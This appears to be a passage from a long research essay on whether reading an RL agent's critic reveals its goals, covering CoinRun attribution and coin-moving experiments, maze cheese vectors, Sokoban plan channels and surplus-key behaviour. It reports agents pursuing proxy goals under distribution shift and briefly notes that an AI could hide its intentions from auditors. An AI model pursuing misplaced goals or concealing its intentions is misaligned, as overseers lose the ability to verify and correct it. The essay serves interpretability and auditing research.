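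One picture yields thousands of attributions, too many to inspect, so the team grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand pictures from play and arranged the attributions in a table $M$, with a row for each position in each picture and a column for each channel. The method approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each direction at each position. Both matrices are non-negative, so directions can add to one another but not cancel. Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most directions were close to a single channel, so the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most to the critic.

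To label a direction, the researchers looked at the patches of game pictures where it was strongest. In their illustration with four directions, the labels are "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". The researchers also grouped the raw activations into 16 directions, which shows what the layer detects whether or not the critic uses it. Those labels included short and long walls as well as coins, while none of the four in the first illustration is a wall.

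### The coin feature and the false coin

The coin direction usually had a positive attribution, as one would expect from a critic trained on a reward for coins. The label "coin" is a simplification, because the direction also responded to one of the speed squares when the agent was running right at full speed, and it responded to coins only in the right half of the picture. The agent always appears in the centre, and coins never appear to its left in the training levels, so the network was never trained on coins in the left half.

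Hilton's team also looked for moments when the critic was wrong. They used generalized advantage estimation, which adds up successive temporal-difference errors and gives later ones less weight. A total unusually far from zero means that events turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated.

In one such case, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background triggered the coin feature. For an agent certain to succeed, the estimate would rise by the same amount if the coin moved from about 50 steps away to about 20. In another case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

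The false coin is better evidence than an image of a real coin. When a real coin comes into view, the agent is also getting closer to its reward, so the critic's estimate should rise anyway. Here there was no coin, so a shape that only looked like one was enough to change the estimate. But the shape happened to be next to a wall, where every real coin in training had been, so this example doesn't show how the critic would respond to a coin in the middle of a level.

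### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

An attribution display can look sensible and still misdescribe the network, so Hilton's team tested theirs by editing the weights. If $v$ is the direction labelled "buzzsaw", the edit applies the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

to the activations before the next layer uses them. This removes the part of the signal that lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Because $v$ was nearly a single channel, the edit was close to cutting that channel's connections to the next layer. The team made a second edit for enemies moving left and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

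| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing one direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had almost no other effect, which is good evidence that the direction carries information the agent uses to avoid buzzsaws. The researchers found this direction by attributing the critic's output, but removing it also changed the actor's behaviour. So when the actor and critic share a network, attribution to the critic can lead an auditor to a feature the actor depends on, even if the agent no longer uses the critic. The experiment can't show that the actor and critic use the feature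 in the same way, because the edit removed it from both.

In the last row, the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, and the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. By that measure, the edit took the agent only about 39% of the way to complete blindness to buzzsaws. Further rounds of editing got it to about 50% before its other abilities suffered. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the display did not show. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about concluding that a critic ignores an object than that it responds to one. If a feature labelled "key" contributes nothing to the estimate, the critic may still be responding to keys in some other way.

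Hilton's team edited the agent to blind it to hazards but did not report doing the same for coins. That test would have been useful even on ordinary levels, where an agent that simply runs right will bump into the coin anyway. If an agent blinded to coins had still finished nearly every level, that would have shown that its success did not depend on seeing the coin. Given the result for buzzsaws, the edit would have to be fairly complete for the test to be informative.

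### How coins and walls can share the credit

Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one image, the buzzsaw direction had negative attribution at one position and positive attribution at the position next to it. The team's best guess was that this came from collinearity, the difficulty of dividing credit between things that always occur together. Their example was coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level.

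Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Hilton's team point out that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates would be the same on every training level. The same would be true if it added 2 points for the wall and none for the coin.

| Credit to coin, wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
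|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3, −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0, +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The three critics would respond very differently to a coin in the middle of a level. If a critic adds up separate contributions from the coin and the wall, integrated gradients recover each contribution exactly, even from ordinary levels. An auditor who saw +1 for the coin and +1 for the wall would know that the critic also assigned value to the wall, and could predict what would happen if the coin were placed away from it.

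However, a neural network may not simply add up the contributions of separate features. The critic might raise its value estimate for a coin only when a wall is next to it, or its coin detector might respond properly only in that setting. In either case, the coin would have a positive attribution on ordinary levels and none where it isn't next to a wall. Integrated gradients would not reveal this on ordinary levels, because their straight path from zero never includes the coin signal without the wall signal.

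The diversity hypothesis, the team's main theoretical proposal, suggests that this problem should be common. According to the hypothesis, a network usually develops features that people can interpret at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, when its training data varies enough at that level, and usually doesn't when the data varies too little. CoinRun generates a new arrangement of objects for every game level, and the network's interpretable features did detect objects. But the coin is always at the far end, so although training strongly favored developing a coin detector, it did not favor distinguishing the coin from the end of the game level.

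To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what percentage of each agent's features were interpretable. With 100 training levels, the agents completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels, and the judges rated between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the agents completed over 99% of unseen levels, and the judges rated between 70% and 96% of their features interpretable. The ratings were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at, and the team stopped once the trend seemed clear. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also varied only the number of levels, so it did not test what happens when a particular relationship between objects never changes.

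### What happened when the coin moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. Hilton's team used this original version, so their agent never had to choose between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

For *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the far end. They then ran the agents on levels with the coin at a random place within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the far end, sometimes hitting the coin by accident on the way. The team revised the paper in 2022 and retitled it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

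Two of the team also described the work in a LessWrong post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username). They added an important check, in which they tested the published model from Hilton's team on the altered levels. It behaved like their own agents, ignoring the coin unless it happened to run or jump into it. So the agent whose critic had seemed to value coins did not pursue them.

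Others have had the same result. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained on ordinary levels ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another retrained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the route to the far end. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

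### Repeating the attribution on the altered levels

The agent's behaviour did not show whether its critic still valued the coin while the actor ran past it, or whether both had stopped responding to it. jbkjr and Langosco investigated this using the tools that Hilton's team had released. On the altered levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution.

jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the grouping into directions using pictures from the altered levels. On ordinary levels, one direction had clearly corresponded to coins. On the altered levels, several directions had coins among their strongest examples, some along with buzzsaws and some with coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The researchers called these results "somewhat inconclusive". They thought the network's sensitivity to the coin depended on context, but they could not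 say how.

The researchers seemed to find a plot of the critic's value estimate over one episode clearer. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it certainly rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. A commenter, adamShimi, agreed with this reading of the graph but asked whether they had tried more than one episode. The 2022 version of the paper made a larger comparison and found that adding a coin to the scene made no discernible difference to the critic's average output.

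That version also includes a simpler kind of attribution, the gradient of the critic's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much that output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Koch and colleagues blurred the resulting maps and scaled each by its largest value. On both training and test levels, the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They occasionally highlighted enemies and buzzsaws too.

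These maps are weaker evidence than they might appear. As with Hilton's team, the signs were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes received positive attribution. Koch and colleagues therefore used only the size of each gradient, which doesn't show whether an object raises or lowers the estimate. Plain gradients also have the levelling-off problem that integrated gradients avoid. Koch and colleagues reasonably concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps are perhaps most useful as a warning sign, since the wall already stood out on the training levels, before anyone moved the coin.

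### Hilton's objections

In a reply to the LessWrong post, Hilton accepted the main result and wrote that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections concerned the repeated attribution, and each suggests a different explanation for the missing coin signal.

The two teams used different versions of the game. The published model was trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the later Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares in the corner. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin. The missing squares matter because the coin direction itself responded to one of them. Hilton pointed out that his team had released weights for both versions. An auditor could therefore repeat the attribution with a model trained on the Procgen version. If the coin then kept its positive attribution,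 the missing squares would be the likely cause of the earlier loss. If the coin still lost it, its new position would be a better explanation. Neither result would affect the finding about behaviour, since Koch and colleagues' own agents were trained on the Procgen version and also ignored the coin.

The grouping step could also have hidden a remaining contribution from the coin. jbkjr and Langosco used the altered levels both to choose the most important directions and to compute the attributions, so the method might not have selected a direction for the coin if it contributed less than before. Keeping the directions from ordinary levels and computing their attributions on the altered ones would avoid this problem. A clearly positive attribution for the old coin direction would mean that the critic still assigned coins some value and the display had missed it. An attribution near zero would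 be much stronger evidence that the original coin feature had lost its influence.

Even a real drop in the coin's attribution could have two causes, because each attribution is an activation times an average slope, and either could have shrunk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin beside the wall produces an activation of 2 and the average slope is 0.01, so the coin contributes 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the coin moves and its contribution drops to 0.002, the activation may have fallen to 0.2, which would mean that the early layers barely detect the coin. Or the activation may still be 2 while the slope has fallen to 0.001, which would mean that the network still detects the coin but its later layers make little use of it. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. Recording the activation and the slope separately would show how much each had changed.

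For an audit of values, the most important distinction is between a critic that can't detect a coin away from a wall and one that detects the coin but gives it no credit. The first has a problem with perception and might value the coin highly if it could recognize it. The second has learned something else about what predicts reward. The attribution is the same in both cases, but a developer would want to fix them differently.

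Finally, Hilton pointed out that the example pictures researchers use to label a direction show the cases where it is strongest, so they can show coins even if the direction gives coins only a small weight. In his own study, one direction had buzzsaws in all of its example pictures but often responded during play to platforms with no buzzsaw on them. The coins in the example pictures for several directions on the altered levels may therefore not mean that the coin detector had split into several. Comparing each direction's average response across all positions with a coin to its average response elsewhere would show whether it had.

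adamShimi had a related doubt. He could not see what the new directions were supposed to establish, because directions from a different environment cannot invalidate the ones that Hilton's team had found.

### Whether anyone ran the checks

Neither jbkjr nor Langosco answered these points in the thread, and nobody appears to have published the results of Hilton's checks. The larger comparison of critic outputs in the 2022 paper suggests that the coin had little overall effect on that agent's critic, but it can't show whether the critic failed to detect the coin or detected it but didn't use it.

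*200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, includes a challenge to build on the Hilton team's techniques and predict the CoinRun failure. *RL interpretability*, a public tracker for that list, shows no work on the CoinRun problem. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because the tracker records an attempt at only one of its problems.

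The experiment most similar to the check on detection and use comes from a maze game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels that tracked the location of cheese. They redirected the agent by changing activations by hand, in some cases by changing a single number. This goes further than attribution because it tests whether the later layers act on a signal once it is present. However, their network was an actor, so the experiment doesn't show how a critic behaves. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to copy the activation of a coin beside the wall into a picture of a coin elsewhere and see whether the critic's estimate rises. If it did, the problem would be that the moved coin produces too weak a signal.

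Recent work on critics has focused on a more direct method. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent in another game, Crafter, by changing one item at a time in its observations and reading the critic's output.

### What the coin feature was evidence for

Hilton's team had good evidence that their critic's estimate rose when it detected a coin on ordinary levels. The attribution suggested this, and the false coin supported it independently. Their edits showed that the same method could find features the agent's behaviour depended on, at least for two kinds of hazard.

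Inferring that the agent was trying to get coins would have been a mistake. Hilton's team did not claim this, and they treated the coin and the end of the level as one event when they defined good news as whatever makes the agent more likely to collect "the coin at the end of the level". But an auditor looking for a misplaced goal in 2020 could easily have made the inference, and so passed an agent that ignored the coin as soon as it was moved. The critic had a coin feature with a positive attribution, the reward was for coins, and the agent collected them on almost every level.

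In CoinRun the attribution was falsely reassuring, because it highlighted the rewarded object and the auditor would have had no obvious reason to look further. A high attribution for a useful key could cause the opposite error, a false alarm.

The most useful part of the first study for predicting the failure was its warning that the coin and the end wall were collinear, so training could not separate them. Koch and colleagues separated them a year later. An auditor could use attribution in the same way by listing the features that contribute to the critic's estimate, then checking which of them always occur together in training. Each such pair is a reason to build a level that has one feature but not the other.

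## Experiments that alter the environment and read the critic

Once a level separates two features, an auditor can skip attribution. The critic returns an estimate for any picture, so the auditor can run it on two pictures that differ only in, say, a coin, and subtract one estimate from the other:

$$\Delta_{\text{coin}} = V(\text{scene with coin}) - V(\text{same scene without coin})$$

This comparison needs no baseline, and both pictures can be real game states. But the result holds only for the scene the auditor chose. For example, adding a key raises critic A's estimate only if a chest is closed, so an auditor needs pictures of all four combinations of key and chest to calculate the interaction term.

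The most useful of these experiments for detecting intrinsic value is the reward-removal test, which changes the environment so that a state no longer leads to reward, then checks whether the critic's value estimate for that state stays high. In CoinRun, this means removing the coin from the end wall and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, the Crafter study, explains what such a comparison can show using a diamond, which an agent can collect only if it has an iron pickaxe. An added diamond would raise the critic's estimate whatever the agent was carrying if the critic had learned only that diamonds go with reward, but should add little without the pickaxe if it had learned the rule. This reasoning is right, but an agent with no pickaxe may still be able to make one, so a nearby diamond still has some instrumental value. A key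 in a maze with no closed chests is a cleaner case because the key has no instrumental value there.

### The coin at different stages of a level

Langosco and colleagues made the comparison in CoinRun with 950 pictures from different stages of the levels. They averaged the critic's output for pictures with and without a visible coin, and estimated the uncertainty of each average by bootstrapping (recalculating it on many random resamples of the pictures). The average was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. The coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage.

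The result for coins in the middle of a level is less damning than it looks, because value depends on how the agent behaves, and this agent runs past coins. A coin off its route is worth very little to it, so a critic that ignored such a coin would be correct.

At the end of the level, by contrast, the agent runs into the coin and receives 10 if the coin is there, but gets nothing by staying if it isn't. A correct critic would give these two pictures very different estimates, but this critic gave them about the same. It therefore fails the reward-removal test, and that conclusion doesn't depend on any view about how attribution should work.

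However, the average effect of a coin could be zero even if the critic responded to coins, because a coin might raise the estimate in half of the pictures and lower it by as much in the other half. Matched pairs of pictures, with a separate difference for each pair, would reveal this. The averages also can't show which part of the picture raises the estimate at the end of a level, because the end has its own arrangement of ground and empty space as well as a wall. The attribution maps pointed to the wall, and a second experiment on the same agent supports them.

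### The wall that the agent could walk through

On ordinary levels, an agent whose goal is to reach the end wall behaves like one that just moves right, because the wall stops them both. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a permeable end wall. An agent that pursued whatever its critic rated highest should stop at the wall, or come back after passing through it.

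The agent did neither. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still heading right. If the runs were independent, this makes it unlikely that the agent would stop more than about 3% of the time.

In the typical episode that the team plotted, the critic's estimate peaked at around time step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin is placed during training. The agent then moved on to states that the critic rated lower. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to value the coin. They describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

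The pictures beyond the wall were unlike anything in training, so the critic's lower estimates there may reflect unfamiliarity more than a preference for walls. Even so, the actor and critic were still inconsistent, because the agent walked away from the states its critic rated most highly.

### Why the actor and critic can learn different proxies

These agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method. For each action the agent took, PPO adjusts the actor to increase

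$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. Clipping keeps any one round of updates from changing the policy too much. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting in the CoinRun experiments, if a good action starts with a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 does not increase the objective further.

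The critic's estimates affect the actor through $\hat A_t$, which the training procedure calculates only for states that the agent meets in training. Critics A and B agree in every training state, but only critic B overvalues useless keys. If they had agreed throughout training, they would have supplied the same advantages. Given the same random choices, two actors in networks separate from their critics' would then have been identical, and an audit could not determine from the actor which critic had trained it.

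The actor may not have copied the critic's goal at all, even imperfectly, as the phrase "proxy of a proxy" suggests it did. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end coincide on the training levels, so a critic that tracked the coin would have produced much the same advantages. The main complication is that the CoinRun actor and critic shared their convolutional layers, so the critic's training could influence the actor by changing the features available to it, as well as through the advantages.

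The actor and critic also have different jobs. Because of discounting, the critic needs a visual cue for how close the end is, and a wall works well. The actor mostly needs to pick a direction, which is to the right on every training level. This plausibly explains the mismatch, though the permeable-wall experiment doesn't test it.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the actor and critic need very different information. An agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The ideal actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The ideal critic needs to know how many parts are still to come, since that determines the remaining reward. But the critic's features don't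 show whether the current part is defective, so an agent that had only those features could do no better than reject every part.

They then measured what real actors and critics learn, using agents trained with PPO on Procgen games. They compared agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents whose actor and critic have separate ones, and calculated mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in each separate network's features differs from that in a shared network's features.

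| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action connects two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

The first row matters most for an audit. Identifying the level helps a critic estimate value, because levels differ in how much reward remains, but features that identify a level often mislead on a new one. In the assembly-line example, a network might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. If critics rely on such features more than actors do, we should expect a critic's estimates to be wrong on unfamiliar levels even where the actor performs well. That is an inference from the table, though, since Garcin and colleagues measured what information the features contain,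 which may differ from what the networks use.

They also found that a separate critic can influence its actor. When they gave the critic an additional training objective, the information in the actor's features often shifted in the same direction. The advantage was the only remaining link between the two, so the critic might have been steering the agent towards experiences that contain more of the information it needs, or the actor might have been learning to extract that information better. The evidence for PPO favoured the first explanation, because the agent's observations contained more information about value but the fraction the actor extracted did not change significantly.

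### What goes wrong if an auditor reads only the critic

An auditor with only the CoinRun critic would predict that the agent runs to the end wall, ignores coins on the way, and stays at the wall. The auditor would be right about the coins but wrong about the wall. This is a partial false alarm because the agent does have a misplaced goal, but not the one the auditor would report. In a full false alarm, where the actor walks past the keys that its critic overvalues, a developer might spend months correcting a goal the agent doesn't have.

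The opposite error is more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. An audit of the critic would then find nothing wrong. Their experiment doesn't demonstrate this case, because their critic also failed to learn the true value function.

An accurate critic predicts the reward its own actor will earn, so its estimate should be low on a level where the agent is about to ignore the coin. As a partial safeguard, an auditor could therefore look for an unexplained fall in the overall estimate as well as for features with too much value. But this works only if the critic is accurate on levels it has never trained on, and the CoinRun critic wrongly gave a high estimate at the end of a level with no coin.

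### Agents whose value estimates choose their actions

How much these mismatches matter depends on how the system uses its value estimates after training. In PPO, the critic guides training and the developer can then discard it, and some methods for training language models use no critic. Other designs still use value estimates to choose actions after training.

In Q-learning, the agent has no separate actor. It learns $Q(s, a)$, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and picks the action with the highest estimate. An error in the estimates therefore affects behaviour whenever it changes which action ranks highest. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives a small example. An agent learns to navigate a two-dimensional space while an imperfect expert occasionally intervenes, and the method adds a bonus to the value estimates at states where the expert does so. If a single critic learns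 from its own estimates with the bonus included, the bonus spreads back to earlier states, much as reward does in the chain of three states. The agent then stops making progress towards the goal and gets stuck. With two critics, one of which learns only from the task reward, the estimates rise smoothly towards the goal. An auditor could have seen the problem in a map of the faulty critic's estimates, because the agent chooses its actions directly from them.

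*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) presents a formal model in which the actor and the critic each have a utility, the quantity they try to maximize. The critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$, where $R$ is the reward and $Y$ is the critic's score for the chosen action, so the critic does best by predicting the reward accurately. The actor's utility is $Y$ itself, so by definition the actor pursues whatever the critic scores highly. But the example has two actions and two states, and the model assumes that the actor always makes the best response to the critic's scores, which the CoinRun actor didn't do when it went through the wall.

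There is a stronger reason to examine value estimates in agents that plan, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organization FAR.AI, explained on the podcast AXRP. A planner considers several possible futures, scores how good each one is, and carries out the plan with the highest score. It may be very hard to work out how a network represents those futures, but an auditor might still find where it compares the scores and uses the highest to choose an action. Garriga-Alonso said he had become less sure of this approach, because an AI could hide its intentions by reacting to its current situation without comparing any futures. Daniel Filan, the host, added that scoring actions doesn't imply a long-term goal, since someone who liked waving their left arm could score every action by whether it involved waving.

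Steven Byrnes goes furthest in identifying the critic with the agent's motives. His essay *The technical alignment problem* (last revised January 2026) concerns a hypothetical future AI that works like a brain. One part proposes a thought or plan, and a learned value function, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The system keeps and acts on plans that score well and discards the rest. Byrnes says such a system has "inner alignment" if the value function's rating of a plan agrees with the reward the plan would actually bring, and he notes that a failure of this kind is usually called goal misgeneralization. Because the fault in this design would lie in the value function's ratings, a critic audit would examine it directly.

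An experiment would still have to separate means from ends. Byrnes contrasts a person who wants to stay alive because life is wonderful with one who is old, ill and exhausted but refuses to die before finishing a novel. Both would rate survival highly today. The reward-removal test would be to see how the second person rated survival after finishing the novel.

Alex Turner, who supervised the study of the maze-solving network, argues that training an agent with a reward does not by itself make that reward the agent's goal. A reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and the agent's later behaviour depends on those computations. The argument extends to the critic under PPO, since the critic's estimates reach the actor only as a push towards some actions and away from others. An actor that has been repeatedly pushed towards moving right need not represent why it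 was pushed that way.

On AXRP, Filan summarized Turner's wider position as he understood it. An agent contains several "shards", or drives that different situations activate, and the strongest one at the time determines what the agent does. Garriga-Alonso thought this was "more right than wrong" and suggested that a trained network might contain a mechanism that simply favors going right, alongside others that plan. The CoinRun actor looks a lot like such a network.

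I expect that whether a critic's estimates reveal an agent's goals depends on the particular system's design. For PPO, the permeable wall experiment is good evidence that the estimates can be a poor guide to those goals.

### Editing the actor

If the critic is unreliable evidence of an agent's goals, an auditor can look for goals in the actor and test them by changing the actor's internal activations. Mini and colleagues did this with a maze-solving agent that Langosco's team had trained with cheese as the reward. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

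In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the agent's pursuit of it. This fits Turner's picture of several drives better than it fits a single goal.

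The team then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels and 32,768 activations. To test the 11 channels that seemed to track cheese, they replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

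Setting a single activation to +5.5 was often enough to send the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The team measured success by the average probability per step of moving directly to the target, which was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. These probabilities multiply along a path, so if they were the same at every step, the agent would have only about a 1.3% chance of completing ten steps without a wrong move with one edited activation, and 2.6% with all 11 channels edited. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

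Mini and colleagues also applied the with-and-without comparison to the activations. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the result a cheese vector. Removing this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. An auditor who tried only the addition would have concluded that the vector didn't matter.

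*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up by another researcher, used pairs of mazes that differed by one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the total activation of channel 121 was about 35 or more when the path led up and no more than about 10 otherwise. On mazes like those in training, when the total at the fork was above 30, the cheese was almost always up. On mazes with the cheese elsewhere, when the total was that high, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but the cheese was up only 39% of the time.

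In a test of 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, switching off channel 121 raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but switching it off isn't a general fix. The agent rarely needs to go up in those mazes, so removing a signal to go up was likely to help.

The same edits could test the critic. In Langosco's maze agents, the actor and critic share the convolutional layers, so a false cheese signal reaches both. If the signal redirected the actor without raising the critic's estimate, that would show directly that the agent pursues something its critic doesn't value.

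### An internal valuation that differs from the critic

A network trained without an explicit planning procedure can develop something like a value function inside its actor. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong move can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an agent's future moves from its activations, to find a plan inside such a network. Garriga-Alonso, who advised on that work, said that researchers could write a new plan into the network and the agent would carry it out.

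In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. Certain channels become active on the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a given direction. Editing these channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of 10,000 moves. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

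The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and both spread along a route. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a Q-function because the activations evaluate actions and determine which one the agent takes.

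This internal valuation doesn't match the reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the activations don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because the network finishes building it first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares in these channels, which would let it account for the penalty on each step. If so, the critic's output includes a penalty that the actor's own valuation leaves out. An auditor who varied the length of the route and read the critic would see its estimate respond sensibly to distance, and would wrongly infer that the agent compares distances when it chooses where to go. The discrepancy is harmless in Sokoban, as they say, but the auditor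 could not detect it from the critic's estimate.

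## Behavioural tests of what agents pursue

If an actor can move away from the states its critic rates most highly, an auditor has to infer the agent's goals from its choices. Keys and Chests is a better game for this than CoinRun because its keys are a means to reward, unlike the wall in CoinRun.

### The surplus keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened.

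The team describes the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because the agent encounters them more often than reward. Average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, though the two kinds may also differ in how much reward they offer.

Nothing in training discouraged this behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in each training maze. Opening a chest uses up a key, so chests always outnumber keys by seven and every key is useful. An agent that ignores the number of chests therefore does as well in training as one that checks it, and the two critics in the worked example are in the same position. In a test maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys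 have no chest to open.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same failure in their version. They recorded the average number of keys in the agent's inventory, reasoning that an agent with at most three chests to open has no use for more than three keys. Across their training set-ups, agents that earned little reward in key-rich mazes tended to carry more keys.

### Three explanations

The agent may have come to value keys for themselves, which would explain why it spent time on keys it could not use. The inventory episodes are harder to explain this way, because an agent that valued owning keys would have no reason to chase the ones it already owned. If the agent valued anything, it was something cruder, such as getting close to a key-shaped patch of the screen.

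Alternatively, the agent may have learned a fixed routine of going to a key if one is visible and otherwise going to a chest. Keys are scarce in the training mazes, so an agent following this routine soon gets to the chests and does well. In the test mazes, there is nearly always another key in view, and after the agent has picked up the last one, the unused keys are still visible in its inventory. The agent might therefore never move on to the chests, even if it doesn't value keys. This routine alone can't explain the agent's behaviour, though, because the agent only occasionally chased the keys in its inventory.

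The agent may also collect keys only to open chests, but fail to register that there are few chests. It would then have the right goal and a wrong belief. This would explain the surplus keys, since collecting every key was correct in training. It wouldn't explain the inventory episodes, because a mistake about the number of chests gives an agent no reason to chase a key it already holds.

More than one of these could be true of the same agent, and the formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't help to choose between them. Langosco and colleagues did the calculation only for scripted paths in a small grid. A path that headed for the goal's former location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that moved mostly at random got 0.07. An agent with a keys-first routine would probably count as goal-directed too, because it navigates competently to each key.

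### Removing the chests

A reward-removal test could distinguish between the three explanations. The auditor builds a maze with one key and only visibly open chests, then lets the episode continue. An agent that pursues keys only to open chests, but miscounts chests when there are a few, should leave the key alone.

If the agent collects the key even when there are no chests, it might still be making a mistake, because it might not detect that they are absent. But then its interest in keys doesn't depend on chests, which again raises the question from the two-critic example of whether this is an error or a value. Under the definition used here, the agent gives keys intrinsic value, whatever the cause.

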